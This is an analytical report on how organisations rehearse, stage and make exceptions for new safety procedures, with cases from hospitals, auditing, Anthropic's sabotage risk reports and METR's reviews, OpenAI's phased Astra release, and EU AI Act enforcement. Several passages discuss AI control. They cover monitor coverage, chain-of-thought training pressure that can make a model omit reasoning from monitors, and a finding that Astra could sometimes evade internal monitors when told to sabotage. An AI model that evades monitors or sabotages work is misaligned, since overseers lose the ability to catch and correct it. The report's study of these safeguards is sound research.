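Hospital staff often rehearse before a new unit opens, with actors or manikins as patients. They look for latent safety threats, the medical term for latent defects that could harm a patient. *Commissioning simulations to test new healthcare facilities* (Kaba and Barnes, 2019) gives missing equipment, inefficient layouts and cramped rooms as examples.

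*Simulation to assess the safety of new healthcare teams and new facilities* (Geis et al., 2011) describes dry runs at a new satellite hospital. Unlike the main hospital, its children's emergency department would have no trainee doctors or subspecialists, so staff could not copy the main hospital's division of work. The team held 24 simulations in the three months before opening, first in a laboratory to settle who should do what, and then in the new building. In the building, they found 37 safety threats involving equipment, staff and resources. They also found that the nurse in charge of drugs had the heaviest workload during resuscitations, and concluded that they had to change how staff delivered drugs.

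Simulations can reveal faults in a hospital's procedures as well as gaps in staff skill. In one exercise, staff moved a manikin representing a patient with chest pain and low blood pressure from an emergency department to a catheterisation laboratory, where cardiologists treat the heart through a thin tube. The exercise showed that the hospital had poor procedures, or none, for moving such patients, handing them over and organising their treatment. More training would not have helped, because the same problems affected every team on those units every day.

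A simulation can reveal only the faults that its scenarios trigger. In an exercise described in the *Proceedings of the Saudi Health Simulation Conference 2018*, staff in Riyadh used 12 scenarios, three actors and two manikins to test a 50-bed emergency department before it opened. Those scenarios can take staff through most of the rooms, but they cover few of the combinations of patients, staffing and broken equipment that a busy department will face in its first year.

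Counts of threats are also hard to interpret because a team that looks harder will find more, and a missing label may count the same as a missing defibrillator. Nobody knows how many of the 37 threats would have hurt a patient if the hospital had opened without the simulations, or how many other threats the simulations missed.

No study appears to compare outcomes with and without a rehearsal, either in similar units or for similar new procedures. Kaba and Barnes write that simulations of this kind examine the process of care, not its outcome. Knight, MacGloin and colleagues (2018) came closer in *Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program*. They reviewed seven years of simulations in a children's intensive care unit in London, and compared the threats staff had found with real safety incidents before and after the unit made improvements. But much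 else can change on a ward in seven years, and the study had no comparison unit without rehearsals.

The results from Edmondson's four heart-surgery teams also don't settle whether rehearsal helps. The one team that didn't rehearse gave up the new operation, but so did one of the three that rehearsed.

### Auditors and engineers

In 2017, the US audit regulator adopted a rule requiring auditors to describe critical audit matters, the parts of an audit that involved especially difficult or subjective judgements, in their published reports. Auditors of the largest companies had two years to prepare, as the rule applied to those companies for financial years ending on or after 30 June 2019. Many firms used that time to draft the new passages for existing clients without publishing them. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, reported in December 2018 that choosing and wording the matters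 took considerable time, and advised auditors to talk to their clients early.

By contrast, many auditors had to learn to test internal controls under section 404 during the first real audits. The later rehearsals let auditors discover the workload in advance, but were less useful for predicting how a client would react to an awkward paragraph that investors were about to read.

In *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), Kripa Krishnan describes the disaster exercises she ran at Google. Once a year, over several days, staff deliberately break live systems and disrupt the company's internal operations. They also keep some experts and leaders out of the exercise to see whether the others can manage without them. A normal rehearsal can hide a team's dependence on such people, because the person who wrote the procedure is usually in the room to answer questions.

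Krishnan's article is an insider's account and does not compare Google with a company that held no exercises. Google has also continued to have outages under conditions its tests had not covered, such as last October's power cut during repairs.

### Anthropic's practice report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a rehearsal of a document that its RSP did not yet require. If a model crossed the policy's AI research threshold, the company would have to argue in writing that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals, but no model had yet done so. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company had never prepared a complete case of this kind. It wanted to learn what problems would come up, find gaps in its safeguards and try out a process for internal and external review.

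The report assessed Claude Opus 4, which customers had been using since May. Anthropic (2025) called the report "not currently load-bearing" under the RSP, meaning the company's compliance did not depend on it.

In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that Anthropic had worked on such cases for more than two years and had tried a couple of exercises about hypothetical future models. Practising on a current model changed the team's focus "quite dramatically", because they had to establish exactly which security measures and evidence the company had.

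Most of the team's work in the last several months was gathering information. They asked who would see it if a model did something strange, whom that person would tell, and whether anyone would receive an alert. To find out, they talked to hundreds of people. They also found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although two or three parts of the safety argument depended on those permissions.

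An appendix to the report lists ten projects that would strengthen the safeguards or the evidence for them. The first is to monitor AI agents automatically across most of their uses inside the company. Anthropic estimated that if the monitor could also intervene, it might reduce the risk more than tenfold.

The exercise also revealed a timing problem. It took about six months, and the report came out 159 days after Opus 4. By then Anthropic had released three newer models, of which the report covered only Opus 4.1. Anthropic had prioritized completeness over speed, so six months is a poor estimate of how long a required report would take. But staff who started from nothing in the weeks before a launch would have been very unlikely to finish in time.

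### An answer that changed under questioning

METR and an internal team whose job is to look for flaws in Anthropic's safety arguments both reviewed an unredacted version of the pilot. Both agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR says it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave things out, which makes the text less useful for monitoring. Anthropic at first indicated that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

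A reviewer who had only collected the completed list would have ended up with a misleading answer. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether the answers matched what they believed. It completed only one interview before the review ended, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Bowman said the external review took a few attempts to set up, because the two organisations had to work out what METR should ask for and which files to share.

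An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published review listed 12, three of them significant, although some of the 12 were new. METR recommended that Anthropic keep better records of incidents, test its monitors against known examples of bad behaviour, and predict models' performance in advance more often. It also wanted tests that could establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

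### From practice to required reports

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to writing similar reports for all future models that advanced the frontier. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, explains that the company no longer wanted its compliance to depend on difficult, subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed the threshold. This report came out soon after the model's launch, whereas the pilot report came out five months after its model's launch. The pilot probably helped, since staff could reuse much of its structure.

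METR received the report on 11 February, when the model was already public. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody reviewing the report before the launch could have had that evidence. The review also came too late to affect the decision to release the model, though a bad finding could still have led Anthropic to restrict or withdraw it.

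METR asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic's revisions settled two significant issues and six minor ones. But some of the weaknesses the pilot had exposed remained. METR had asked for better upper limits on the models' abilities, and now objected that the main evidence for such a limit was a small staff survey. During the pilot period, an AI supervisor had checked 10 percent of the code edits and commands that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, made for most employees. Anthropic had put wider monitoring at the top of its own list of improvements, but METR still recommended raising coverage from 10 percent to nearer 100.

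The new report also left out a useful item from the pilot report. The pilot report had listed large-scale use of Claude by another major AI developer among the circumstances that would put its conclusion in doubt. METR asked Anthropic to restore this item, but the revisions did not resolve the request.

Anthropic's broader Risk Report came out the same month. METR (2026) reviewed its section on the risk of AI automating research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The main evidence was the same survey, in which 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

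METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50 percent, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a serious risk. Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 out of 15, with one answer missing.

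METR found no sign that the follow-up had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1 percent". Testing the questionnaire on a few colleagues might have exposed the missing option before anything depended on the results. METR also suggested tracking more direct signs of AI progress, such as improvements in algorithms over time. By August, Anthropic was estimating how much AI had sped up its work, which was closer to what METR wanted.

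| | Pilot report | Opus 4.6 report | Research section of the February Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | 6 March to 27 April 2026 |
| Length | 69 days | 21 days | 52 days |
| Effect of revisions | Issues fell from 23 to 12 | METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones | METR dropped one significant issue and one minor one, expecting corrections |
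| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed, partly because of weeks of public use | Agreed, but only with evidence from outside the report |

Anthropic had the power to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR changed only the wording of one minor issue, to protect confidential information. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. With the veto, Anthropic could in principle have kept a harsher verdict private, and outsiders had to trust it not to.

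The pilot covered only sabotage by a model, so it missed the gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards. The pilot report mentioned that screening for misuse such as bioweapons development ran "heavily but not universally on internal traffic", but the team had no reason to pursue this.

### Commercial pressure

No launch depended on the pilot, so METR could call part of the argument weak without anyone losing a sale, and Anthropic could spend two months on revisions. A dry run therefore gives little evidence of what people will do when each extra day costs money and a competitor has just released something better. OpenAI held dry runs before GPT-4o and still rushed the final tests through in a week.

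A rehearsal can at least make that kind of time pressure easier to see. If reviewers needed five days in the rehearsal and get two in the real run, anyone with both schedules can ask what they left out. When people argued over whether a week was long enough for GPT-4o, outsiders could have compared that week with the time the dry runs took, had it been published.

### An invented rehearsal

A hypothetical AI company that has never had a model cross a threshold in its risk framework decides to rehearse a crossing with a model it has already released. Staff run the real evaluations, write the real report and test the real safeguards as if the model were due for release in 14 days, the time the company normally allows between finishing a model and launching it.

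The evaluation takes 12 days, the review 5 and the safeguard testing 10. Together they take 27 days, 13 more than the company has. Each department had thought its own part would fit, and nobody had added up the three figures. The obvious remedy is to do some of the work at the same time.

| Arrangement | Total | Days over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage after the previous one | 27 days | 13 |
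| Safeguard testing during the review | 22 days | 8 |
| Safeguard testing during the evaluation | 17 days | 3 |

Even the fastest arrangement is three days too long, and staff would have to test the safeguards before they knew exactly which abilities the model had. It also leaves no time to repeat an evaluation if the result is unclear. A four-day repeat would extend the schedule from 17 days to 21. The company can allow more time before launches, or start the evaluation earlier on an unfinished version and then check that the final one doesn't differ in ways that matter. Choosing between these options is much easier before the sales department has announced a date.

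To test whether the reviewers would notice a problem, which the timings don't show, someone outside the evaluation team plants a fault in the reviewers' copy of the results. For example, the report might list ten attempts at each task when the logs contain only one. That person records the fault in a sealed note, so that nobody can argue afterwards about what the reviewers should have found. One fault is a weak test, since reviewers who catch half of such faults would have an even chance of catching it. With four faults of similar difficulty, those reviewers would miss all of them only about 6 percent of the time (0.5 to the power of 4), so missing all four would suggest that the reviewers catch fewer than half.

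The rehearsal also has to end in a "no", whatever the results. Otherwise staff will practise only approval and won't have tried refusing a launch before they need to. The head of the review has to get the refusal to the person who can stop a launch, that person has to give the order, and the engineers have to cancel a mock release on a test system. An observer times each stage and notes where the message is delayed.

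Suppose the refusal reaches the head of product within an hour, but she has no authority to cancel a launch. Only the chief executive does, but he is on a flight and the rules don't name a deputy. The order takes 19 hours to reach the engineers, who then discover that the release in one region starts automatically. The company can fix both faults within days by naming a deputy and adding a manual approval in that region. It still won't know whether the chief executive would give the order if a real launch were scheduled for the next morning.

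Before starting, the company must also decide what to do if the evaluation suggests that the released model has crossed the threshold. Staff may be tempted to dismiss such a result because the exercise was only practice, especially when customers are already using the model. But if the result is genuine, it counts, and the rehearsal becomes the procedure's first real use. The plan should therefore name the person who will decide whether the result is genuine and specify how quickly the safeguards must follow if it is.

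## Staged rollouts and how much they can reveal

In a staged rollout, staff use the procedure on real cases whose results count, rather than on the few chosen cases of a rehearsal. The rollout starts with a small part of the procedure's scope, so anything that goes wrong affects fewer people.

Suppose an AI company wants a new classifier to block requests for help with making weapons. Staff start with 1 percent of messages, chosen at random rather than from friendly customers, who would make the early results look too good. They run the whole procedure on that 1 percent, including the blocking, the customers' appeals and the calls to the engineer on duty at night. Before starting, they write down what would make them stop, such as the classifier blocking more than one harmless message in 200. They also watch another 1 percent of messages that the classifier doesn't touch, in case complaints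 rise for some other reason. If the results stay within the limits for a fixed period, they extend the classifier to 10 percent of messages, then half, then all.

A company has to set the stopping conditions before the rollout starts because reversing it gets harder at every stage. Once the sales team has told customers about the new protection, a manager who sees seven wrongly blocked messages in 1,000 can easily convince themselves that the limit had always been ten.

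The comparison group also has to be large enough. If 1 percent of conversations normally end in a complaint and the classifier doubles that to 2 percent, staff need about 2,300 conversations in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If it raises complaints only to 1.1 percent, they need about 163,000 per group.

While a staged rollout applies the classifier to only 1 percent of messages, an attacker can use the other 99 percent, a drawback that staging a new login page doesn't have. If the danger is serious, it may be better to apply a strict version of the control everywhere and loosen it gradually, or to limit access to the model until the control is ready.

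### Shadow mode

Before the classifier blocks anything, the company can run it in shadow mode, where it records which real messages it would have blocked but lets them all through. Staff then read a sample of the records. If the classifier would have blocked 3 percent of students' chemistry questions, staff find out without any of those questions being blocked.

Shadow mode tests whether a control would act at the right time, but not what happens when it acts. Cloudflare's killswitch, for example, failed only in code that ran after it had skipped a rule. A shadow version that only recorded "would have skipped this rule" would not have revealed the failure.

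Shadow mode also leaves out people's reactions. Attackers can't learn to get around a classifier that never blocks them. Shadow mode would not have shown China's regulator that traders would rush to sell before a trading halt. A review board that only records that it would have refused a launch doesn't have to defend that refusal to the head of sales.

### How many uses it takes to see a fault

If a control fails at random on a fraction p of its uses, the chance that it has no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, this chance must fall to 5 percent, which takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) uses. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses, that is about 2,995 uses. A trial of 1,000 uses would have only a 63 percent chance of revealing it.

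The same formula puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n uses without a failure. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one failure in those n uses would have been more than 95 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the three comes from ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. The rule is slightly too pessimistic when n is small. After ten uses without a failure, it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

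The 26 percent bound is a cautious limit on the chance of failure. After ten clean uses, the best guess under the rule of succession is that the next use has about an 8 percent chance of failing. Someone deciding whether to rely on a control in an emergency would probably care more about the bound.

The table compares two procedures. One is the invented classifier, assuming it screens 10,000 messages a day in its first stage (1 percent of a million). The other is a company's twice-yearly decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

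| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time for the classifier | Time for the threshold decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 1.5 minutes | 5 years |
| 29 | 10% | About 4 minutes | 14.5 years |
| 299 | 1% | About 43 minutes | About 150 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 7 hours | About 1,500 years |

The classifier's first stage can therefore reveal a one-in-1,000 fault in a day. Staging the threshold decision can reveal only faults so common that a dry run would probably have exposed them too. Even the five years in the first row are optimistic, because companies rewrite their frameworks, and a run without faults under one version is only partial evidence about the next.

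A company can still collect evidence on the parts of a rare decision that it can repeat. For example, it could send the people on call 60 practice alerts over a year. If they answer every one in time, the upper bound on their failure rate is about 5 percent. But the company can't learn from practice alerts whether the chief executive would cancel a launch.

### When the arithmetic is too optimistic

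The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. If staff notice only one failure in ten, they need about 30,000 uses instead of 2,995 to have the same chance of catching a one-in-1,000 fault. If they notice none, no number of uses will reveal the fault, which is how Anthropic's classifier gap lasted through 133 million exchanges.

It also assumes that the uses are alike in every way that affects whether the fault appears. Google released its faulty quota check region by region in 2025 and saw no problem, because the faulty part never ran during the rollout. Similarly, 2,995 clean messages in English are little evidence of how a classifier handles Thai.

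Dangerous requests are also rare, so the classifier's figures are less impressive than they look. Suppose that one message in a million is a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon. The first stage would then receive such a message about once every 100 days, and even at the full million messages a day, collecting 2,995 of them would take more than eight years. A staged rollout can quickly measure how often a classifier blocks harmless messages, but measuring how often it misses harmful ones takes much longer. Companies therefore pay testers to attack the classifier, although testers may not try what a real attacker would.

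OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release illustrate both problems. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If some type of misbehaviour never appeared in that many tasks, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 18,000. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. A lack of flags is weaker evidence if the model can evade the monitor, and a simulation contains only the situations its designers included.

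Finally, a rollout reveals a fault by letting it cause a failure. A rollout long enough to have a 95 percent chance of revealing a fault will have about three failures on average if nobody stops it early. Stopping at the first failure reduces the harm, but not by enough if a single failure could be catastrophic.

### A checklist introduced one unit at a time

When an organisation has already decided to introduce a procedure everywhere, it can choose the order by lot. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, because a chart of who has the procedure looks like a flight of steps. With five units, it might look like this:

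| Unit | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| E | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a staged rollout to test the World Health Organization's surgical checklist in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. Across 4,475 operations, complications fell from 19.9 percent without the checklist to 11.5 percent with it. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but that difference could have been due to chance.

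The stepped-wedge design corrects a weakness of the before-and-after studies in Ontario and the eight pilot hospitals. If care was improving anyway, that improvement inflates the checklist's apparent effect in a before-and-after study. In a stepped wedge, units still waiting for the checklist also improve, so researchers can separate the background improvement from the checklist's effect. Drawing lots also prevents the keenest units from going first by choice, which was the problem with Opower's early sites.

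According to *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials*, nurses recorded whether teams were using the checklist, while the researchers took patients' outcomes from the hospitals' administrative databases, so the outcome data didn't depend on who recorded checklist use. The regional ethics committee considered the project a service improvement and did not require patients' consent.

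Another advantage of introducing the checklist to a whole unit at once, rather than to patients chosen at random, is that contamination is less likely. Contamination occurs when staff carry habits from one group of patients to the other. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the checklist, warns of this problem and describes an Indian trial that assigned 700 individual patients to have the checklist or not. The teams in that trial knew which patients had been assigned the checklist.

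The review also criticises the Norwegian trial. The groups differed in their mix of specialties and types of anaesthetic, and patients in the checklist group were more likely to need emergency surgery, though the emergency cases would, if anything, make the checklist look worse. A more serious problem is that the researchers left out the 25.6 percent of operations in the checklist group where staff had not followed the checklist, without establishing why they hadn't. The Dutch figures suggested that staff skip the checklist for the sickest patients, so leaving those operations out could make it look more effective than it was.

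By a rough calculation, the exclusions could account for the whole improvement only if about 44 percent of the excluded patients had complications, more than twice the rate before the checklist. That seems unlikely, so the checklist probably helped, though by less than the headline figures suggest. The result is also evidence against the view that checklists do nothing in rich countries. But Norway's complication rate before the checklist was about five times Ontario's, which suggests that the two studies counted complications differently.

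A stepped wedge could also test this report's hypothesis directly. Because units start on different dates, researchers can compare all the units' first months of use with their sixth months, and separate the effect of a procedure being new from the effect of a bad winter. However, five units would provide only five first months, so the trial would need many more units to measure anything but a large effect.

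### Who received Astra first

OpenAI released Astra, its first model rated Critical in cybersecurity, in phases in September 2026. It kept ordinary access to the model separate from access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI first gave those abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI would not name. The version for everyone else could help review code and fix flaws but would refuse, for example, to write a working attack to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the company planned to loosen these limits for approved defenders "in the coming weeks".

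Ordinary access began on 3 September with organisations in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* describes them as a limited set. Access then widened much faster.

| Date in September 2026 | Who could use Astra |
|---|---|
| 3rd | Selected organisations in Daybreak Access |
| 4th | Business and Pro customers, and the cheaper Plus plan in some products |
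| By the 7th | All the main paid plans, and developers through OpenAI's interface |
| 9th | Users of ChatGPT's voice feature |

Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to Business and Pro customers a day after the launch. Notebookcheck reports that Plus subscribers got it the same day in Codex and Work, but not in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI added it to the voice feature on the 9th, according to the company's release notes (2026).

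There is no public sign that OpenAI used what it learned from the first organisations to decide when ordinary customers got access. In its announcement, it promised to include them "over the coming days", without conditions. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* describes angry complaints from Pro subscribers, who were used to getting new models on the first day. OpenAI's chief executive apologised, and the company gave paying users an extra reset of their usage limits for every day they waited, so it had a reason to finish the rollout quickly.

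In a day, OpenAI could notice that a model keeps crashing or that its safeguards interrupt half of all tasks, and it may have checked for both. But a day is much too short to learn whether criminals can misuse the model. The first customers were also a poor sample for learning this, since OpenAI had chosen organisations that defend computer systems. They were well placed to notice when Astra refused legitimate security work, but OpenAI could learn little from their good behaviour about what a stranger with a stolen credit card would do.

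According to Semafor, OpenAI limited the first phase to businesses to give them time to address vulnerabilities, which may have mattered more than collecting evidence. One day is a short time for either. The lasting protection came from the limits on Astra's hacking abilities, which stayed in place when ordinary customers got access. Those limits weren't perfect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of requests, leaving other safeguards to catch the rest.

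The advanced abilities came closer to a true staged rollout. OpenAI said it would watch how Astra performed with the alpha testers and widen access once it was confident of "the right calibration", Forlini reports. This made the next stage depend on the first, but the condition included no number or date, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI expected the safeguards to stop some legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was deliberately starting with more friction than it ultimately wanted and would adjust the safeguards later. Starting strict makes sense for a dangerous ability, because overly strict safeguards waste customers' time, while overly loose ones could help an attacker.

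### Staging the procedure itself

Releasing a model in stages is different from phasing in the procedure that governs it. By the time the first customer used Astra, OpenAI had rated it Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. Watching customers use it could test the safeguards but could not show whether OpenAI's staff would make a sound decision about the next model. A company makes such a decision only once per model, however many stages the release has.

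OpenAI extended one part of its procedure, monitoring, in stages, though not by design. It said in August that it had focused its monitoring on its staff's use of leading models and on the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, and Forlini reports that OpenAI didn't know about it until a week later.

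The company then extended monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it added all other internal use of Astra with tools, and at the launch it added customers' use. It reviewed its paused research tasks one at a time, starting with safety research, and let each resume only when it met the new security rules.

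OpenAI started with the work it thought was most dangerous and left the rest uncovered. This was a sensible order, but an accident prompted the first extension. A partial rollout needs a date for the next stage as well as a condition for stopping, or the first stage can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

AI companies can stage the rollout of a new safeguard in several ways. They can start with one source of traffic, such as business customers, with one product, such as a programming tool, or with their most capable model. They can also start with one type of risk, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3 early with classifiers that covered only biological weapons. Each choice leaves some uses uncovered at first, and combining them multiplies the number of gaps to track. For example, four traffic sources, three products, three types of risk and two models make 72 combinations.

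A company needs a permanent inventory of the routes to its models. Astra alone could be reached through ChatGPT, Codex, OpenAI's developer interface, two outside cloud services, the company's own research systems and, within a week, a voice feature. For each route, the inventory should state whether the safeguard is on, who is responsible and, if it is off, when it will be turned on. Nobody should open a new route until it has an entry and has passed a test.

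An inventory can't include a route that everyone has forgotten, so the company also needs an independent count of requests. If its servers answered 10 million requests yesterday and the classifiers checked 9.6 million, 400,000 requests bypassed the classifiers. The total has to come from the servers or the billing records, because a faulty setting can turn off a classifier's own log. Comparing the two counts daily might have exposed Anthropic's classifier gap within days instead of after eleven months.

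## Written exceptions for a first use

Even if a company rehearses a procedure and introduces it in stages, a step may not be ready for the first real decision. An outside tester may be booked up, or a tool may arrive a month late. Managers can then postpone the decision, record the missing step as done, or go ahead under a first-use exception, which is a limited, temporary written permission to fall short of the full requirements.

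Postponing is the safest choice, and for some steps it is the only acceptable one. But if the rules treat every missing step alike, a manager who can't delay a launch over a late translation check is likely to call the check complete. Because of that false record, an auditor has no reason to look at the step again, and the next team will plan as if it could be done in the time available. With a written exception, the step is still incomplete on launch day, but people know that and someone has to finish it. An exception might also have given OpenAI an alternative to arguing about what its rule meant for GPT-5.3-Codex.

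One objection to written exceptions is that staff who know they can skip a step may put off starting it. Another is that an exception may become permanent, because each month without an accident makes the missing step look less necessary. US rules on internal controls offer a test of both objections, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave relief to two groups of companies in different ways.

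### New companies and small companies

Under the original rules for section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a company that sold shares to the public for the first time would have had to complete both the managers' assessment and the auditor's opinion by the end of that financial year.

The SEC relaxed this in December 2006. Its final rule, printed in the Federal Register (2006), lets a newly public company leave both parts out of its first annual report, but the company must say in the report that it has done so and must comply in its second. The SEC reasoned that a first annual report is a large job, and that companies would assess their controls better and more cheaply with more time. Two commenters objected that the controls were too important to leave out, while another wanted the relief to cover two annual reports.

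This is close to a first-use exception. Each company gets it once, investors can see it, and it ends automatically. But it has no list of essential controls that managers must still assess, and no temporary substitute for the missing work.

For small companies, those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, the SEC instead repeatedly postponed the requirement. They made up about 44 percent of US companies that filed regular reports.

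| SEC decision | Auditor's part due for financial years ending on or after | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 15 April 2005 | Original deadline |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 | Auditors needed time to adopt a new standard |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 | Guidance for small companies was in preparation |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 | The guidance was not finished |
| December 2006 | 15 December 2008 | The auditing standard was under revision |
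| 2008 | 15 December 2009 | The SEC was studying the costs |
| October 2009 | 15 June 2010 | Companies needed time to read the study |

Each reason was sensible, but small companies had little cause to believe any of the deadlines would hold. In the 2006 rule, the SEC set new dates for both parts of section 404 and said it would consider moving them again. The Council of Institutional Investors was the only one of 36 commenters that did not support that postponement. It pointed to anecdotal evidence that small companies had not used the earlier postponements to prepare.

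The SEC responded by separating the two parts. Managers of small companies had to start assessing their controls for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2007, a year before auditors had to give an opinion. For that first year, managers had to state that no auditor had checked their assessment, and the SEC reduced their legal liability for it because an auditor might contradict it a year later. This kind of protection could make managers more willing to assess their controls honestly, but it could also make them less careful.

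Mondaq's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act Section 404(b)* counts the October 2009 postponement as the sixth. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said it would be the last, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC Gives Smaller Public Companies a Six-Month Extension* (2009). *SEC extends SOX 404(b) compliance date—again—for non-accelerated filers*, by the law firm Cooley, commented that "it appears that they actually mean it this time", unless Congress intervened.

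In 2010, Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's part, though their managers still had to assess the controls. Posner (2020), in *SEC's Carve-Out from SOX 404(b) for Low-Revenue Companies*, reports that the SEC later voted three to one to extend the exemption to some larger companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

### What the exemptions saved

The auditor's part was expensive for small companies. Pillsbury's *Dodd-Frank Act Exempts Non-Accelerated Filers* cites a 2009 SEC survey in which companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares paid a median of almost $440,000 a year for it. For a company with $40 million in such shares, that would be 1.1 percent of their value every year. Faegre Drinker's *SEC Again Extends Sarbanes-Oxley 404(b) Deadline for Smaller Reporting Companies* (2009) reports that companies with $50 million to $150 million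 in publicly held shares spent five to seven times as much on section 404, relative to their assets, as those with more than $700 million.

None of these figures measures what investors lost. The Council of Institutional Investors argued in 2006 that smaller companies were more prone to errors in their accounts and made up most accounting fraud cases. If so, Congress removed the outside check where investors needed it most. But the check was far from perfect, since most companies that later had to correct their accounts had not disclosed weak controls beforehand.

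The small companies' case therefore supports the objection that exceptions become permanent, but it doesn't show that permanence was a mistake. If the audits cost more than they were worth, Congress was right to make the exception permanent, and the postponements spared companies the expense while the SEC gathered evidence. The postponements failed at their stated purpose of preparing small companies for an audit. Only anecdotal evidence suggests that they also encouraged companies to delay.

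How each exception ended probably matters too. New companies lose their relief one at a time, when their second report is due. Small companies all faced the same date, so they had a common reason to lobby against it, and the SEC could move it for all of them with one vote. A legislature can still add a longer exemption, but tying the end date to each company's own first use at least avoids a single deadline that they would all have reason to oppose.

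### Europe's year of good faith

The European Union tried a one-year exception for AI companies. From 2 August 2025, its AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Independent experts completed a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out ways to meet those duties, only about three weeks before the duties took effect.

The European Commission promised leniency to companies that signed the code and did not fully implement it at once. During the first year, its AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. It would not consider them to have broken their commitments or reproach them for violating the AI Act. In separate guidance on signing, the Commission wrote more cautiously that the AI Office "will not necessarily consider" such companies to have broken their commitments, which leaves room to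 act against a company that signs and then does nothing. The Commission gave cybersecurity measures as an example of what might take time.

The AI Office had no power to enforce these duties during the first year, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so its promise gave up less than it might seem. Companies that didn't sign had to show that they complied in some other way and could expect more requests for information. The promise was therefore partly an incentive to sign.

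Enforcement began on time, on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

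The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

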